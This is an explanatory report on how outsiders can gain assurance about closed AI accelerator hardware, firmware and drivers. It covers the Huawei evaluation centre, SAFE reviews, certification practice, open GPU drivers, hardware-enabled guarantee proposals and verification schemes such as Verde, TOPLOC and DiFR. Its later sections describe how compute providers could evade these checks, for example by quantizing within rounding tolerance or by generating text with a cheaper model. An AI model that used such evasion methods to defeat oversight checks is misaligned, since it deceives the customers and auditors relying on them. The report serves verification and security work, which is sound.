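The best-documented attempt to connect closed source code with running products concerns telephone networks. British operators used equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and the government wanted to limit the risk. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, says that it directed the centre's work. The minister Oliver Dowden,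 quoted by Verdict, said the centre was part of Huawei to protect the company's intellectual property.

The inspectors had unusually good access. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* reports that the centre had 38 staff, who needed the same security clearance as British intelligence officers. British security teams approved the building, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code. The head of the NCSC chaired the Oversight Board, and a Huawei executive was deputy chair.

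The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* concluded that the centre had provided assurance that risks to national security were "sufficiently mitigated". In 2018, the oversight board reported that two problems had since come to light. Huawei's headquarters had been sending the centre only a subset of the source code, and Huawei's engineers could not get a consistent binary when they built the same product repeatedly. Huawei delivered all the code again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than before. The 2016 conclusion therefore probably rested in part on incomplete code.

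The centre and Huawei began with four pilot products. They aimed for binary equivalence, a weaker standard than a reproducible build, because it allows differences that the engineers can explain.

| Year of the work | Products or builds matched to their source code | The board's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One of the four pilot products | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | No further product confirmed, and no UK operator could deploy the first one | Limited assurance |
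| 2019 | Eight builds | Limited assurance |
| 2020 | Eight builds, possibly the same ones | No overall improvement in quality, but better assurance expected under a new law |

The causes were ordinary defects in Huawei's build process. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported in 2019 that the build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, that some tools did not always produce the same output, and that components with the same version number differed significantly. These defects also made it hard to tell whether a repair in one build had reached another. The centre and the NCSC concluded that redesigning the build process from scratch would be better than continuing to match individual products.

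The eight matches described in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board annual report 2020* gave confidence that the centre had inspected those particular products. But they came from a special project, not from Huawei's normal build process, so the NCSC doubted that they would last. The centre also had to analyse different code for each operator, including five versions of one 5G base station for four operators. Huawei claimed that these versions came from a global product line, but the board had no evidence of this, so it couldn't benefit from inspections in other countries.

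The centre was much better at finding flaws than at ruling them out. It reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018 alone, and the NCSC concluded that Huawei's engineering had serious and systematic defects. The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects, but that judgement covered only what the centre had found and did not rule out back doors. The HCSEC Oversight Board warned that a link between source and binary "in no way confers an assurance on either engineering quality or security".

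In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei cited a programme to improve its software engineering, with an initial budget of $2 billion, and maintained that its collaboration with the UK was working properly. The board also regarded the discovery of flaws as a sign that the arrangement worked. The arrangement did find flaws, but some of the vulnerabilities persisted in later versions, and in 2019 a repair to one product introduced another major issue.

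Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The audit covered matters such as budgets, staffing and planning, but deliberately excluded the quality of the technical work, which the NCSC assessed itself. According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, six of the centre's nine hardware requests in 2020 arrived late, and a contractual matter limited which products the NCSC could choose to examine. The board was still satisfied that the centre was independent, and because it published these problems, the public had unusually good grounds to agree.

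American sanctions changed the arrangement more than anything in the source code did. In 2019 the US put Huawei's British subsidiary on its Entity List, which restricts access to American technology, and this delayed some of the centre's tools and equipment. In November 2020 the centre moved to a new company that was not on the list but that Huawei still owned indirectly. Huawei was also replacing American components with new ones that the centre would have to analyse. After the US tightened its rules in May 2020, the NCSC feared that it could no longer provide enough assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them.

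The UK government's *Huawei legal notices issued* bans new Huawei equipment in 5G networks and requires operators to remove existing equipment by the end of 2027. The oversight board's 2021 report was its latest public one when City AM published *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years*, although the centre was still working. The government has since ended the board and says "stronger departmental governance arrangements" have replaced it, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

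### Firmware reviews for data centres

According to Microsoft, each data-centre operator obtained security audits of the devices it bought, but usually nobody else received the assurances. Microsoft and Google therefore worked with the Open Compute Project, an industry group, on a common review process called SAFE (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement). The Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs and other accelerators among the devices SAFE is meant for.

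Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, explain the process from the point of view of NCC Group, an approved reviewer. The vendor supplies internal documents, circuit diagrams and access to its experts. The reviewers first work out who might attack the device and how, and then choose among three scopes, each of which includes the previous one:

- Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities that could compromise a component, and can include a review of the firmware's source code.
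- Scope 2 examines how components work together and which of them trust each other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks and can include hands-on tests of the hardware.

Reviewers may also need the code that describes the circuits of the most sensitive parts, such as the root of trust, which later security checks depend on. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends examining that code in addition to physical tests.

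A SAFE review gives the vendor a confidential report, not a pass or fail grade. A short version becomes public only if the vendor asks for it, so a missing report could mean that nobody reviewed the product or that the vendor disliked the result. The reviewers can also refuse to issue the short version if the vendor withheld too much information. The vendor can't claim SAFE endorsement without a published report.

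An endorsement applies to one combination of product and firmware. For a new release, the vendor shows the reviewers what has changed, and they concentrate on the additions. According to Converge Digest's *OCP launches Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement program*, one of the programme's aims is to have more devices reviewed continuously in this way instead of only once.

Microsoft hired NCC Group (2023) for an early SAFE review of Caliptra, a design for a root of trust inside data-centre chips, and the full report is public. IOActive refers to a public report on a product from the memory maker SK hynix. Both are relevant to accelerator systems, but neither reviews the firmware that manages an accelerator, such as that of NVIDIA's GPU System Processor. A buyer offered such a review should ask whether the reviewers rebuilt the binary. If they only read the source code, they have not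 confirmed that the binary was built from it.

### Certified software that carmakers can't read

Carmakers can buy closed accelerator software with a safety certificate. The international standard ISO 26262 grades the safety requirements for a car's electronics from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest. NVIDIA sells a safety-certified version of DRIVE OS, the system software for its automotive chips. NVIDIA says in The Ojo-Yoshida Report's *With Nvidia, It's Always Take It or Leave It* that the testing organization TÜV SÜD certified version 5.2. At that time NVIDIA had certified version 6.0 internally for uses up to ASIL D, but TÜV SÜD was still assessing it.

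The certificate requires customers to follow a list of usage rules and leave the system components unmodified. Some carmakers complain that the certificate isn't enough, because certain applications require them to inspect and test all the code, and NVIDIA's CUDA libraries are closed. Two safety engineers at the consultancy PrecisionPro Engineering add that carmakers may reasonably want to alter the low-level driver, for instance to reduce delays.

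Jim Keller, who worked on Tesla's own chip from 2016, says Tesla decided to write its own software for NVIDIA's hardware. Tesla's engineers found it easier to debug their own code than to guess what the closed libraries were doing. Keller now runs Tenstorrent, a chipmaker that competes with NVIDIA and reposted the article, so he has a commercial interest in this argument. NVIDIA replies that keeping such code private is common and doesn't make it less safe. In its view, customers need tools such as safety manuals, which explain the remaining risks and the customer's responsibilities.

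NVIDIA's answer is reasonable for a carmaker that uses the product exactly as certified. A carmaker that departs from those conditions has to carry out a "qualification", which means comparing its own requirements with what the component does and running its own tests to convince its safety assessor. One expert in the article calls this a huge undertaking. Without the source code, the carmaker also faces the usual limits of testing.

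A certificate for DRIVE OS also doesn't show that the carmaker's neural network recognizes pedestrians. It doesn't cover NVIDIA's data-centre software either, even where that software shares code with DRIVE OS, so a hospital that runs a model on a data-centre GPU can't rely on the certificate.

### Graphics processors in the cockpit

Aircraft makers faced missing design data earlier, when they began to use commercial graphics processors for cockpit displays. Aviation certifiers normally want evidence of how engineers developed a part, but commercial chips were not necessarily designed for aircraft. The hardware standard DO-254 therefore contains separate considerations for commercial parts. Certification authorities also issued a position paper, CAST-29, on graphics processors in airborne displays.

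The simplest solution is for the chipmaker to sell the certification evidence. Digital Engineering's *Airbus Defence and Space Adds AMD GPUs, OpenGL Drivers to Display Systems* (2015) reports that Airbus Defence and Space chose AMD graphics processors that came with certification packages for the chip and its driver. A commercial vendor can therefore supply such material when the customer's market requires it.

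An aircraft maker that lacks a graphics processor's design data can cite the chip's service history, meaning a long record of use without dangerous failures. It can also add a monitor to guard against misleading displays. A plausible but wrong picture, such as a false altitude, is the main danger with a display because pilots are more likely to notice a blank screen. Cross-Tech's *GPU Safety Monitor* watches the processor to prevent such errors, and its seller says it helps certify systems at the highest aviation safety level. The monitor can be much simpler than the graphics processor, which makes it easier to examine. The aircraft maker can also limit the consequences of an error, for instance by using the chip only for displays and keeping separate backup instruments.

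Some companies avoided the graphics processor altogether, including Quantum3D, which sold software that draws the display on other hardware. In Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IGL helps lower cost and power in avionics graphics systems*, promoters of this alternative point out that military systems can stay in use for 20 years, while commercial graphics chips become obsolete much sooner. They also say that driver updates make certification harder. They had a product to sell, but the difficulty is real, and it is greater for AI accelerators.

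### Yearly chips and monthly drivers

Service history is the hardest of these methods to transfer. Suppose 100,000 accelerators of one type run continuously for a year without a certain failure. That is 876 million hours, and by the formula for clean tests, the failure rate is probably below

$$\frac{3}{876{,}000{,}000} \approx 3.4 \text{ per billion hours}.$$

If the vendor changes the driver every month, each version accumulates only 73 million hours, and the limit rises to about 41 per billion. Some of the older evidence still counts, since most of the code stays the same, but nobody can tell how much without knowing what changed. A new chip generation every year makes the hardware's record obsolete too. The record is also weak evidence about silent errors, which operators may not have noticed.

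How well a chip's output can be monitored depends on what the chip computes. A cockpit computer has the altitude that the display should show, so a simple device can check the picture against it. A chatbot's answer has no such reference, although a second chip can repeat the calculation. Limits on use are easier to carry over from aviation to AI. A hospital can require a doctor to check each AI summary against the medical file, and it can keep the old software until someone has assessed the new version. But while it waits, it keeps running a driver with known security flaws.

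The Huawei centre gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to review every release. In 2018 its 38 employees completed 39 evaluations of single products and three of larger systems, or about one per employee. If an accelerator vendor maintained three versions of its driver and updated each one monthly, reviewing the year's 36 releases at that pace would occupy nearly all the centre's staff. A government or a large cloud company could pay for that, but finishing each review before the next release would be harder.

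SAFE's method of reviewing only the changes would save much of this effort if the changes are small, but Huawei's patches often replaced a significant part of the product. Reproducible builds would help even more, because a computer could automatically match each new binary to its source code, leaving the assessors free to read the code. The Huawei centre spent years on this matching because Huawei's build process was poor. An accelerator vendor with a well-run build process could offer assessors reproducible builds at little extra cost, without publishing any code.

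Who chooses the assessors matters as much as how fast they work. A SAFE review may be enough for a cloud company that worries about ordinary flaws, even though the vendor controls what becomes public. A government that suspects the vendor of hiding something would want to vet the inspectors and direct their work. The British government did both in Banbury, even though the inspectors worked for Huawei. Huawei accepted this because it wanted to sell to British operators. NVIDIA might have similar reasons to admit inspectors from an important market, but it would need to be sure that they wouldn't pass its designs to a competitor.

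## Open drivers, firmware and chip designs

A vendor that publishes a component doesn't have to find an assessor whom everyone trusts, because a hospital, a competitor or a foreign government can examine the component itself or hire someone to do it. How much they learn depends on what the vendor publishes:

| What the vendor publishes | Example | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | NVIDIA's library manuals | Correctness, by testing whether the part behaves as the manual describes |
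| Source code to read | The firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), if NVIDIA published its source | Correctness and hidden functions in the published code, but not whether the chip runs that code |
| Source code to rebuild and install | NVIDIA's open kernel modules | Identity, correctness and hidden functions of that software, if the compiler is sound |
| Circuit design | NVDLA, an accelerator design from NVIDIA | Correctness and hidden functions of the design. For identity, a laboratory must compare finished chips with it |

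The right to install is valuable because owners who compile a driver themselves know which source code it came from, so they don't have to match the vendor's binary to the source. Owners can't install their own firmware on a chip that accepts only firmware signed by the vendor, so readers of the GSP's source code would still need a reproducible build to confirm that the vendor's binary came from it.

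### What NVIDIA opened and what it moved into firmware

NVIDIA spent about a year moving driver work from the host computer to the GSP, a processor on the GPU, before it opened its kernel modules in 2022. It credited this move with making the open code ready for production use on data-centre GPUs. The move also had an engineering purpose, because the GSP can reach the hardware's internals faster than the host can, according to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*.

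The technical blog threedots.ovh compared the files in an early release. The main part of the proprietary kernel driver was 44 MB, and its open counterpart was 6.3 MB. The open driver works only with the GSP, whose firmware file was 39 MB. These sizes exaggerate how much logic moved into the firmware, because the proprietary driver also supports older GPUs and contains firmware for them. By the blog's listing, only about 10 MB of the GSP file is executable code, and most of the rest is data. Still, the move let NVIDIA keep a significant part of the driver closed without running closed code in the host's kernel.

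Open kernel modules are a real improvement for the owner of the host computer, since code in the kernel can do almost anything to the machine. They help much less if someone wants to know what the GPU does with patients' data. The CUDA driver also stayed closed. *NVIDIA Transitions Fully Towards Open-Source GPU Kernel Modules* (Armstrong, 2024) announced a full move to the open modules, but NVIDIA still supplies the same software outside the kernel with both the open and closed modules.

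The way NVIDIA publishes the code also makes it less useful for audits. Each release is a snapshot from a larger shared code base. NVIDIA accepts corrections from outsiders, but these may not appear as separate changes in the public record. An auditor can compare two releases line by line and still not learn why a line changed. All parts of the driver must come from the same release, so a hospital that has paid for a review of one kernel module can't keep that module and update only the CUDA driver.

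Researchers, including Gu and colleagues and the GPUBreach team, have used the open code mainly to study the parts that stayed closed.

### Drivers from outside NVIDIA

Volunteers had long maintained Nouveau, a Linux driver for NVIDIA GPUs based on reverse engineering. Engineers at the software company Red Hat then started Nova as its successor. According to Phoronix's *The New Rust-Written NVIDIA "NOVA" Driver Submitted Ahead Of Linux 6.15*, Nova supports only GPUs with a GSP, because NVIDIA's firmware on that processor handles much of the driver's work. The first submission had only about 700 lines of code.

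NVIDIA now works on Nova too. *Nova* (Krummrich and Hubbard, 2026), a conference talk by one engineer from each company, describes a driver developed entirely within the official Linux project. This should suit auditors better than snapshots, because Linux developers discuss and record changes in public. But Nova was not ready for general use in October 2026. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux* reports that Nova could start the GSP firmware on GPUs from Turing to Blackwell and perform some basic functions, but support for running CUDA programs was still only planned. Nova is meant to eventually replace NVIDIA's own open modules, though it would still depend on closed firmware.

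The project has already improved the public documentation. The Linux kernel documentation's description of how Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start was written for Nova's developers. The same documentation describes how software can change a GPU's settings, including error correction and confidential mode, through its security processor without installing new firmware. Each setting has a current value and a stored value that applies after the next start, so an auditor should check both.

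A newer project, nvdriver, replaces NVIDIA's main kernel module with code its developers wrote with AI-assisted reverse engineering. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* calls it experimental and notes that nobody has independently verified its performance claims. nvdriver still needs NVIDIA's firmware binaries and closed user-mode driver. Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features* reports that it can run the memory of a Tesla V100 about 26% above its standard clock speed. That might make errors more likely, and tests run with NVIDIA's driver would not reveal them. An assessment should therefore record which driver was installed.

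Open source code may also be written from confidential documents. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Has Been Supplying NDA'ed Docs To Red Hat* quotes Red Hat's David Airlie as saying that NVIDIA gave the company a lot of information under a non-disclosure agreement. He used it to add Blackwell support to NVK, an open driver for the Vulkan programming interface. Few people can check his public code against the information NVIDIA gave him.

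AMD's open drivers have a similar gap. Airlie also helped start RADV, a community Vulkan driver for AMD GPUs, and says its developers had practically no specifications. They relied on an older open driver and ten years of experience with AMD's hardware. RADV became good enough that AMD gave up its own open Vulkan driver and backed RADV instead. But AMD's firmware remains closed. Phoronix found that AMD's firmware files for Linux came to 80 MB for about a decade of GPUs, and NVIDIA's GSP files to 62 MB for three generations. File size is a poor measure of how much the firmware controls, but both companies' open drivers depend on a lot of closed code.

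### A small open part inside a closed chip

A vendor could also publish only the part that protects the rest, usually the root of trust. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open-source root-of-trust designs. With an open root of trust, outsiders can check how the chip verifies signatures and whether it measures everything it should, but they don't learn what the firmware does after it passes the check or whether the matrix units calculate correctly.

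*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests OpenTitan or Caliptra as a basis for something more ambitious. The British research agency ARIA commissioned this proposal, which is meant to let rival states check each other's use of AI chips:

1. A "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions that pass in and out, and some of the chip's internal state.
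2. It checks a claim, for example that a model's training used fewer than a certain number of operations, and signs a certificate that reveals nothing else about the model.
3. A sealed enclosure surrounds both processors. If someone tries to open it, a separate mechanism wipes the secret keys.
4. The owner of the chip, or a group of states, decides which rules the processor enforces. It could stop the AI chip from working if nobody installs the required updates, for instance every three months.

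The companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argues that the guarantee processor would be much easier to audit than the accelerator. It could be smaller and simpler, speed would matter less, and the chipmaker could publish the processor's design without revealing trade secrets. To guard against a back door added in the factory, three manufacturers could each supply a guarantee processor, and the device would follow the majority.

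But keeping the guarantee processor simple limits how much it can check. Ideally, according to the report, it could repeat the work of one of the 192 computing blocks on a Blackwell GPU. That takes about 0.5% of the GPU's computing power, which is a lot for a part that is supposed to be easy to understand. A slower processor could check fewer results. Even a fast one would catch errors only in the work it repeated, and it couldn't tell whether a permitted calculation served a harmful purpose.

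*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* also recommends that companies open existing modules such as NVIDIA's GSP. The advantage is that the GSP is already in the GPU and, according to the companion report, has access to everything there, including the memory controllers. Opening its firmware would let auditors see most of how the GPU is managed, but they would have a very large amount of code to read, since the firmware already contained roughly 10 MB of executable code in 2022. They would also have to trust the closed circuits that run it.

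A new guarantee processor would also take years to deploy. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* estimates that chipmakers would need one to four years to add it to all leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if work had started when the report appeared in April 2025, the changeover would have ended between late 2028 and early 2033, but the report's goal was deployment by 2027. Retrofitting would be faster, for instance by replacing the network card through which an accelerator communicates with other servers, but an attacker could separate such an add-on from the accelerator more easily than a built-in processor.

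### Thirty-one requests to an open accelerator

Outsiders can examine the NVDLA accelerator in detail because they have its circuit design. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* examines one of its blocks, the CSB master, which receives configuration requests and forwards them to the other blocks. Each 50-bit request contains an address, the data to write and two control bits, but nothing that identifies the sender or its privileges.

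An automated workflow built on language models listed what needed protection, described possible attacks, and wrote the tests. These were meant to find out whether the CSB master would accept requests from a sender without privileges. In a simulation of the circuit, the researchers sent it 31 requests:

| Test | Requests |
|---|---|
| Write to the main memory interface | 1 |
| Write to three other blocks involved in moving data | 3 |
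| Read from the main memory interface | 1 |
| Write to all 17 valid targets and one unused address | 18 |
| Write to the memory interface in quick succession | 8 |

The CSB master accepted all 31 requests and forwarded 30 to the blocks they addressed. The remaining request, to an unused address, went to an internal dummy that the test equipment didn't monitor.

The study counts the 30 forwarded requests as security violations, but they amount to one finding. Requests contain no information about privileges, so the CSB master cannot check them, and any forwarded request would have counted as a violation. The published code shows the same thing at line 468, which permanently sets the signal that tells senders the block is ready. Readers can check the result by looking up that line or repeating the simulation.

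Gu and colleagues had to ask NVIDIA what the H100's readable registers were for. With the circuit design, they could have traced each register to the circuit behind it.

The missing check may not be a weakness in a finished product, because the company that builds NVDLA into it can block unauthorized requests before they reach the CSB master. This is one of three remedies the study recommends. The others are to add information about the sender to each request and to accept a request only after an authorization check. The study therefore doesn't claim that products with NVDLA are vulnerable. It also didn't test NVDLA's arithmetic or look for hidden functions elsewhere in the design, and a simulation can't show whether a factory built a particular chip correctly.

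### Objections to opening designs

Chipmakers' most obvious objection is that they would lose trade secrets. This objection is strong for the matrix units and the compiler, because a competitor could learn from them how to build a faster product. It is weaker for the code that checks signatures, which contributes little to a chip's speed. NVIDIA made its open kernel modules the only option for new GPUs, which it is unlikely to have done if publishing them had harmed it much. But vendors also use software to reserve some functions for expensive products, and nvdriver's developers say it unlocks several of these functions on consumer cards. A vendor may therefore fear losing income from its expensive products even if its code contains no secrets.

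Published designs can also help attackers, as the GPUBreach team's use of NVIDIA's driver shows. Cryptography is designed to stay secure when everyone knows the method and only the key is secret, so publishing a signature check should do little to weaken it. Makers of tamper-resistant hardware, however, commonly rely on secrecy because attackers have more of an advantage against physical protection, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The paper found four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification for cryptographic hardware, but little public information about their defences. This secrecy is hard to reconcile with the proposal's aim of making the whole security system open. A chipmaker could publish the design of the guarantee processor and keep the layout of the tamper sensors secret, but a rival state would then have to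 trust the enclosure.

Publishing also creates work. In 2022 NVIDIA said its driver didn't follow the Linux kernel's design conventions and so couldn't be merged into the kernel, and the Nova developers are now writing a new driver. But outsiders may take over some of the work, as they did with AMD's Vulkan driver.

Export control is a good reason not to publish the complete design of a leading AI chip, since a government that restricts sales of the chip will not want its rivals to have the plans. Publishing the design of a root of trust would give those rivals little help in building a fast accelerator, and it might make some controls more acceptable. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes using the guarantee processor to verify a chip's approximate location. If the processor's design were open, a foreign buyer could read it to see what else the processor does, though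 the buyer may still refuse a chip that reports its location. China's regulator had no such design to consult when it questioned NVIDIA about the H20.

Finally, published code may go unreviewed. In 2024 a back door turned up in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* (2024) uses this case to argue for variety. Many Linux systems ran other versions, which limited the damage. Google commissioned the study, which compares closed AI features on personal devices with modular ones. It mostly uses "open" to mean that users can choose their AI provider, so it is not evidence for publishing chip designs. NCC Group warned that closed products make customers depend on the vendor's security practices and make outside assurance harder, but it had not yet seen such harm from AI products.

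Publishing code or a chip design gives reviewers access to it, but someone still has to pay them or persuade them to volunteer. Automated tools like those in the NVDLA study may reduce the cost, although the researchers stress that simulation or formal proof must confirm a language model's findings. A buyer who hears that a component is open should therefore ask who has reviewed it, which version they reviewed, and whether that version is the one on the chip.

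## Checking results without trusting the chip

An auditor who can't read a chip's design can still check its results. If a second processor repeats a calculation and gets the same result, the result is probably right, whatever firmware the first chip runs. Power meters and network recorders can add evidence about how much work a data centre did.

This approach tests whether the declared work is correct and complete. It provides little evidence about leaks, because a chip can return the right answer and still send a copy of the data elsewhere. It also does not rule out a dormant kill switch, because a chip with one computes normally until someone triggers the switch.

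### Three hundred records out of a million

Recomputation means repeating a sample of the declared work on other hardware:

1. For each piece of work, the operator sends the auditor a hash of the inputs, the model and the outputs. The operator can't change a record later without changing its hash.
2. The auditor picks some records at random, after receiving the hashes.
3. The operator discloses those records. The auditor checks them against the hashes and repeats the work on hardware that the auditor trusts.
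4. The auditor compares the results. A record counts as false if they differ by more than an agreed tolerance.

Suppose 1% of a million records are false and the auditor checks 300. The chance of picking at least one false record is

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 95\%.$$

The same 300 checks would be enough for a billion records. But if only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one, and the auditor needs about 3,000 for a 95% chance. In the treaty example, where inspectors had to account for all but 0.3% of a data centre's capacity, they would need about 1,000 checks a year, provided each record represents the same amount of work. Sampling can't reveal a job that the operator never recorded, so inspectors also need an independent measure of the total work done.

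The calculation assumes that every check gives the right result. If the comparison misses half of the false records, the chance of catching one with 300 checks falls to 78%. If the comparison wrongly flags 1% of honest records, an entirely honest operator has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks. The auditor then has to determine whether there are more alarms than honest work would produce. An 80% chance of detecting that 1% of the records are false requires about 1,000 checks.

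The auditor also has to choose which hardware to repeat the computation on. Two NVIDIA Hopper GPUs would produce the same imprecise 8-bit sums, so comparing their results would not reveal the imprecision. A chip from another manufacturer is less likely to share a design error or a hidden function, but it rounds differently, which makes an exact comparison harder.

### Cheating within the tolerance

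An honest provider's answer can differ from the auditor's because of rounding, the order of addition or the batch size. An auditor who allows for these differences will also miss some cheating. For example, a provider can save money by quantizing a model (storing its numbers with fewer bits), and the small errors this causes can look like ordinary rounding.

Customers already get noticeably different results from different providers of the same model. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations of companies that serve the open-weight model Kimi K2. Some companies' versions were only 61–72% similar to a reference version, judged by coarse statistics on how the model used software tools. Either configuration mistakes or cheating could explain the differences.

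Machines that run the same computation as claimed can still produce different results, and researchers have tried two ways to deal with this. One is to make the results match to the last bit, so that any difference is suspicious. The other is to measure how much the results normally differ and look for larger or more systematic differences.

### Verde's two providers and a referee

In *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a client gives the same job to two providers and accepts the result if their answers match exactly. If the answers differ, a referee with a much smaller computer finds out which provider is wrong.

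Suppose the job is a training run of a million steps. Both providers send the referee hashes of the model's state at 100 points, 10,000 steps apart. The referee finds the first hash that differs. The providers repeat only the 10,000 steps before that point and send another 100 hashes, which narrows the dispute to 100 steps. A third round narrows it to one. For that step, both providers send the referee hashes of every operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation with the same inputs but different outputs and repeats it, which takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

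The client gets the right result if at least one of the two providers is honest. If both return the same false result, no dispute arises. Arun and colleagues therefore want providers that are unlikely to collude or to share a source of faults, such as a data centre they both rent.

The referee can only be sure who is wrong if two honest providers always get identical results, even on different GPUs. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps for this purpose. It lets a GPU compute the cells of a matrix product in any order, but it always adds the terms within each cell in the same order. That leaves some of the chip's parallel units idle. These are the resulting increases in running time over the standard software:

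| GPU | Model | Inference | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T4 (16 GB) | Llama-1B | 218% | 374% |
| A100 (40 GB) | Llama-1B | 58% | 67% |
| A100 (80 GB) | Llama-8B | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning only) |

All these runs used FP32. RepOps supported only that format because GPUs follow the public arithmetic standard more consistently in FP32 than in shorter formats, which most AI services use. Yuan and colleagues found that FP32 doubles running time compared with BF16, so switching from BF16 to RepOps might make Llama-1B about three times slower on an A100, and the client has to pay two providers. That is still far cheaper than a cryptographic proof, which according to Arun and colleagues costs at least 10,000 times as much as the work it proves. RepOps also guaranteed identical results only for jobs on a single GPU, which excludes the largest models.

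A user can't impose a fixed order of addition on a closed library. Arun and colleagues compared RepOps with cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed library for neural networks, and note that they couldn't see all its optimizations or add their own. A closed routine may still give the same bits every time on one type of chip, as Thinking Machines Lab observed for matrix multiplication, but the user can't make it give those bits on another type. Someone who needs the same bits on both can replace the routine and accept the loss of speed. A checker could also imitate the closed arithmetic in software, as *Hawkeye* and Cankaya do, so the provider could keep its fast library.

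### TOPLOC's 128 largest numbers

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) presents a check that allows for rounding differences between machines that run the same model correctly. It uses activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. After every 32 tokens, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer and packs them into a 258-byte record. The auditor runs the finished text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the record. The method uses the largest activations because rounding disturbs them less than small ones.

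The auditor compares the exponents, the powers of two that set the size of each number, and accepts up to 38 mismatches among the 128. Where the exponents match, the fractions must also be close. In tests with different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Runs where the provider secretly added instructions to the prompt had at least 67, even when the addition only told the model to praise tacos. Runs with a different model had at least 125.

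Ong and colleagues report no false positives or false negatives in these tests. But they chose the thresholds after analysing the errors in the same experiments, so the method may make mistakes on new data. They also expect trouble with slight changes to a prompt or model, and found only a small margin between BF16 and 8-bit inference.

Recording the activations takes the provider 0.26 milliseconds per token. Checking is fast because the auditor already has the whole text and can process all its tokens at once, while the provider had to generate them one after another. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a model with help from computers that the organizers didn't trust, and using TOPLOC to check their work. The check ran up to 100 times faster than the original work, and the organizers could speed it up further by checking only random batches. They rewarded providers for valid batches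 and penalized them for invalid ones.

The penalty has to be large enough to deter cheating even though most batches go unchecked. Suppose the auditor checks one batch in 20, and cheating saves the provider half of its pay for a batch. A provider that gets caught loses its pay for that batch and also pays a penalty. Cheating stops being profitable when the penalty exceeds the pay for nine batches.

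Even with better thresholds, TOPLOC would show only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could generate the answer with a cheaper model, run it once through the model it claims to use, and submit valid activations.

### DiFR and the shared random seed

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of tokens. A language model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. To pick one at random, the software can add a random number $g_i$ to each score, multiplied by the temperature $T$, and take the token with the highest total:

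$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence. If the provider and the auditor use the same seed, they should pick the same token unless their scores differ. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched.

For the rest, a method called Token-DiFR measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total in the auditor's calculation. If the auditor gets 8.31 for "know" and 8.29 for "have", and the provider's answer contains "have", the gap is 0.02, which could easily come from rounding. A gap of 3 would suggest that something else went wrong. The method caps the largest gaps, averages them all over many tokens, and compares the average with that of honest runs.

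Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three models with about a million tokens per configuration, and allowed one false alarm per 100 honest batches. With 300 tokens, they could detect almost without error that a model had been quantized to 4 bits. Detecting reduced precision in the cache, where the model keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The provider's only extra work is using the agreed seed.

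The results were weaker when the honest runs came from different GPUs. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the simple average could no longer detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs mixed A100s and H200s, though other ways of combining the scores helped. Honest runs of this model with software from Hugging Face also differed from the reference about as much as runs with the reduced-precision cache did. An auditor who accepts that software would therefore have to accept a provider that secretly uses the cache to save memory. Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for that model and argue that users have to decide which differences they will accept.

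Activation-DiFR is an improved version of TOPLOC's approach that compresses the activations with a random projection. It detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. Like TOPLOC, it can't show who chose the tokens, so the DiFR paper recommends combining it with Token-DiFR where the stakes are high.

| Method | What must match | Errors in tests | Cost to the provider | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
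| Verde | Every bit | None expected between honest providers | 58–374% more running time for Llama models, and a second provider | FP32 and one GPU only |
| TOPLOC | The largest activations, roughly | None, with thresholds fitted to the tests | 258 bytes per 32 tokens | Doesn't show which model wrote the text |
| Token-DiFR | The chosen tokens, on average | Very few at 1% false alarms, more with mixed GPUs | None beyond the shared seed | Needs hundreds or thousands of tokens |
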